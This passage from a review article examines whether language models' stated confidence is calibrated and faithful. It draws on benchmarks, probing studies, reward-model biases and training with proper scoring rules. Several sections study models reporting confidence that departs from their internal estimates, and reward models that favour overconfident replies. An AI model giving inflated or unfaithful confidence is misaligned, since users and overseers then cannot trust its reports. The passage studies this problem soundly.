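In an appendix, Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases, and token probabilities tended to be higher.

This supports the comparative claim, but the researchers point to a serious problem with their own test. Their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next mention of C is almost certain, however doubtful the reasoning was. The token probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat itself, which makes it a weaker baseline for stated confidence to beat.

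The results are less favorable to stated confidence when the model does not reason first. In the small open models that Kim and Kang tested, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, against about 0.31 for token probability. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702. Token probability's AUROC was 0.568 when measured after a bare question and 0.757 when measured after the full prompt that had produced the answer. The 0.757 figure is the relevant one for someone who already has the model's own answer and its probabilities, and it favors token probability.

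Xiong and colleagues had found something similar on GPT-3. With the several-guess prompt, the probability of the answer's key tokens had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on all five datasets they compared, and a lower ECE on three.

Kim and Kang also found signs that small models' confidence barely depends on whether the answer they are rating is correct. They supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability. Confidence was about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. On TriviaQA, it was 11 points higher when a correct answer was written in its standard form instead of another accepted form, so the form of an answer seems to have affected confidence more than its correctness did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than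 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

None of these small models is close to GPT-4 in ability, so the results don't overturn Tian's for large models. But they do show that the comparative claim doesn't hold for chat models in general. Outside Tian's own tests, the evidence for the claim is strongest when asking for confidence is compared with sampling and the questions don't involve long calculations.

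### Newer models

There are signs of progress on the absolute claim. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, for which Scale Labs compute a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. When OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini took it in 2025, their errors were far lower than those of all earlier models, according to Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*

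A wider comparison, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter were mathematics questions and a quarter were spatial puzzles about objects. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter in a Harry Potter book. The rest had answers that were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

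Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

That baseline makes the five models look worse than they are, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 69% of the time and always gives 69% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, which is shown in the last column of the table.

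| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
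| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, two of the five low scorers gave somewhat useful confidences, two gave almost useless ones, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave seriously harmful ones. It is also one of the newer models in the group, so a recent model can still be badly calibrated. The human's score improved the most under the fairer baseline, but it comes from only one volunteer.

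The top scores may also make the models look better than they are. The test mixes questions that most of them can solve with others that nobody could answer without having been there, and the prompt explains that 25 means a random guess. A model can earn much of its score by recognizing the type of question, which is useful but easier than telling which of two similar calculations went wrong. The benchmark covers only stated confidence, so it can't show whether sampling or token probabilities would have done better.

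In the most recent figures, from September 2026, two strong models differed sharply in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had AI agents answer questions using a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 of its answers. Its confidence in those averaged 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. With irrelevant documents added, Fable 5 was mildly overconfident in the answers it rated at 90% or higher, averaging 93.5% confidence and 89% accuracy.

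This is weak evidence. Sánchez is the only author and works for a company, and the 123 answers come from 41 synthetic questions, each asked three times. The grading program also rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million", which makes models look more overconfident than they are. Across six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong came with at least 80% confidence, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading.

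These figures and the *Confidence Bench* results suggest that some leading models can now state well-calibrated confidence on some tasks. Calibration still varies too much between models to assume that a new one will be well calibrated.

### A finding that Tian's paper did not report

Some later papers cite Tian for the idea that RLHF raises models' stated confidence, which the 2023 experiments did not test. Michael and colleagues cite the paper when they suggest that RLHF might make models more overconfident when they report their confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that instruction tuning and RLHF push stated confidence further towards certainty, and cite Tian among their support.

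Tian and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF only on Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. They did not ask the base model to state its confidence, so they could not compare its stated confidence with the chat model's.

The claim could still be true, but the two studies that did compare stated confidence before and after tuning disagree with each other (Sanz-Guerrero et al.; Tao et al.).

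## Is a well-calibrated stated confidence an honest one?

Calibration studies compare a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. Testing whether that confidence is honest requires comparing it with the model's internal estimate instead. Researchers call stated confidence faithful when it matches that estimate.

### One without the other

Suppose a model's internal estimate is 95% for half of its answers and 45% for the other half, and both estimates are accurate. If it writes "70%" beside every answer, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But the stated confidence leaves out the difference between the two estimates, which a user would need to decide which answers to check.

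A model's stated confidence can also be faithful but badly calibrated, like a person's honest mistake. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time and state 99% confidence in it.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of faithfulness for replies in ordinary language:

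$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

Here $d_i$ is the decisiveness of the $i$-th claim, the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. The model's confidence in the claim, $c_i$, is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict it. If $c_i$ matches the internal estimates in the example above, the model that always writes "70%" scores 0.75, because its stated confidence is always 25 points off.

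Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on factual questions. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most stayed below 0.6. These models are now old, so the scores are more dated than the definition.

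Yona and colleagues' measure treats the frequency of sampled answers as the model's real confidence. This is debatable, because stated confidence was often better calibrated in Tian's tests. If all the samples agree and the model writes "70%", the measure would count the 30-point difference as unfaithful, even if 70% is closer to the truth. Whether the model is being dishonest depends on whether it has a different internal estimate, which researchers can only find out by looking inside it.

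### Evidence from inside models

Miao and Ungar recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, in three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters. They then fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model got a question right. Another explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

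Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model therefore had usable information about its chances of success, but its stated confidence mostly followed something else.

Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, so Miao and Ungar also searched for the most strongly correlated combinations of the two signals, and found no correlation above 0.40. A simpler method, which compares average activations for high and low values of each signal, gave a cosine between the two directions of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But that prompt asked for the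 confidence first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so the request to solve the problem is a likelier cause than the reasoning itself.

They then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, and added a vector to the activations that pushed the stated confidence towards it. On a mathematics test, this cut ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The experiment shows that the added vector controls the confidence the models state. It is weaker evidence that the models can report honestly, because the researchers fitted the probe to known results and could have printed its estimate instead.

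In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request for confidence. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

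When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a question on which the model had low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect. The model had therefore assessed its answer before it reached the request for its confidence.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues prevented the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its confidence, from drawing directly on the question and answer. The stated confidence changed in only about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. With a short prompt, cutting off access to the line break changed it in about 21%. They conclude that the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. This is probably not the only way the model arrives at its stated confidence,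 because when they scrambled the answer and then restored the activations at the line break, only about a quarter of the lost confidence returned.

The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. This extra information could help explain how stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probability, though it doesn't guarantee better calibration. In this study, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

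Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. They could both be right, because a model can faithfully report a stored assessment that misses information held elsewhere in the network. The timing also differed, since Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before answering, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. A direct test would measure the angle between the accuracy signal and the stored confidence in one model after it has answered. For now, the evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects something real inside the model, but it may fall well short of the best estimate the model could give.

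### How a reward can favor honest reports

A reward can encourage a model to report its best estimate by using the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $p^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model's report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when $p = q$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model reports $q$. With $q = 0.6$, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

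Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way. They propose giving the model a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for errors. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

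Even training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the penalty depends on whether the model's answers are correct, and the model can lower it by using any cue that predicts success. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who report low confidence on questions that look difficult, regardless of what they know. A model that did the same could become better calibrated without consulting its own knowledge.

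### Reward models that prefer confidence

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to score replies as people would. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a preference dataset and attached either a high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or a low one (0 to 3). When two copies of a reply differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even for replies that people had rejected.

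Leng and colleagues also found that two models stated high confidence more often after preference training than before. This directly supports the claim that some later papers wrongly credit to Tian. But more confidence did not always mean worse calibration. In a Llama 3 model they trained themselves, ordinary RLHF lowered ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose by 19 points and ECE fell by 18.

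To correct the bias, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies people had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. On science questions answered directly, this cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.011 compared with ordinary RLHF, but AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The model's average confidence was now about right, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much as if it had always written "70%". If the model had better information to report, its stated confidence was calibrated but not faithful. With step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.039 and AUROC also improved, from 0.58 to 0.66.

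### Training with a proper scoring rule

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. With the penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, honestly reporting a chance $q$ of being right gives an expected reward of $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

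They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other datasets as well.

| Training | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Brier penalty added | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| None | Six others | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
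| Right-or-wrong reward | Six others | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Brier penalty added | Six others | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower its average confidence. Some of the gain on HotpotQA may come from the easy cue of missing text, because the researchers had removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. That can't explain the gain on the other datasets. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, however.

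Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidences were consistent with one another. When the model rated the same answer several times, its ratings mostly agreed. Its confidences in competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, as they should, but to more than that on other datasets. A faithful model should pass such checks, but a model that consistently relied on how difficult a question looked could pass them too.

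In *ConfTuner*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models with a version of the Brier score. It scores the probabilities that the model gives to each confidence level it could write, and they prove that, like the original, it is a proper scoring rule. The training therefore rewards calibrated confidence, but the proof does not show whether the model bases its estimate on its own knowledge or on surface cues.

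A good reward may also fail if the model rarely states low confidence, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before training. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The failure was only partial, though, because the finished model had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 before training.

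Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. This step lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so most of the improvement there was in calibration.

### A failed experiment and a test of self-knowledge

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) reports a failed preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, sampled ten answers to each training question and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the plan, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to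 learn from. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model now gave almost only two confidence values, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%, so it had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent without becoming well calibrated. The training targets also depended on an answer key, because they counted right answers rather than agreement alone. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%. The training therefore taught the model to predict its accuracy, which can differ from faithfully reporting its own estimate.

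Park and colleagues come closest to testing whether training improves self-knowledge. They asked a model a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They then made many slightly altered copies of the model and shifted its weights towards the copies that scored best on both tasks. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B answered yes to the second question for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%.

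To rule out familiarity with the questions, they taught models invented facts before this training and tested them on those facts afterwards. The models had never practiced judging whether they knew these facts, but they became better at it. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and languages. This is better evidence than a fall in ECE that models can access their own knowledge, though the models gave only yes-or-no answers and the reward still depended on whether their answers were right.

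### From short answers to long texts

In 2023, Tian and colleagues suggested that good calibration on short answers might help with long texts. Tian and Mitchell, again as equal first authors, pursued this idea in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. They had language models write several biographies or medical answers for each prompt, scored the texts automatically without human labels, and used DPO to train the models to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

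They built the scores in two ways. One checked each claim against reference texts. The other measured a model's own confidence by turning each claim into a short question, sampling answers and counting how often they agreed. Both improved factual accuracy. The best models' rate of false claims was 58% lower than Llama-2-7B-Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers.

The second method shows that confidence on short questions can improve a long text, as Tian and colleagues had hoped in 2023. However, it measures confidence by how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, rather than by the confidence the model states. It also doesn't train the model to express its confidence in each claim. The trained model makes fewer false claims, but it can state the remaining ones as firmly as the true ones.
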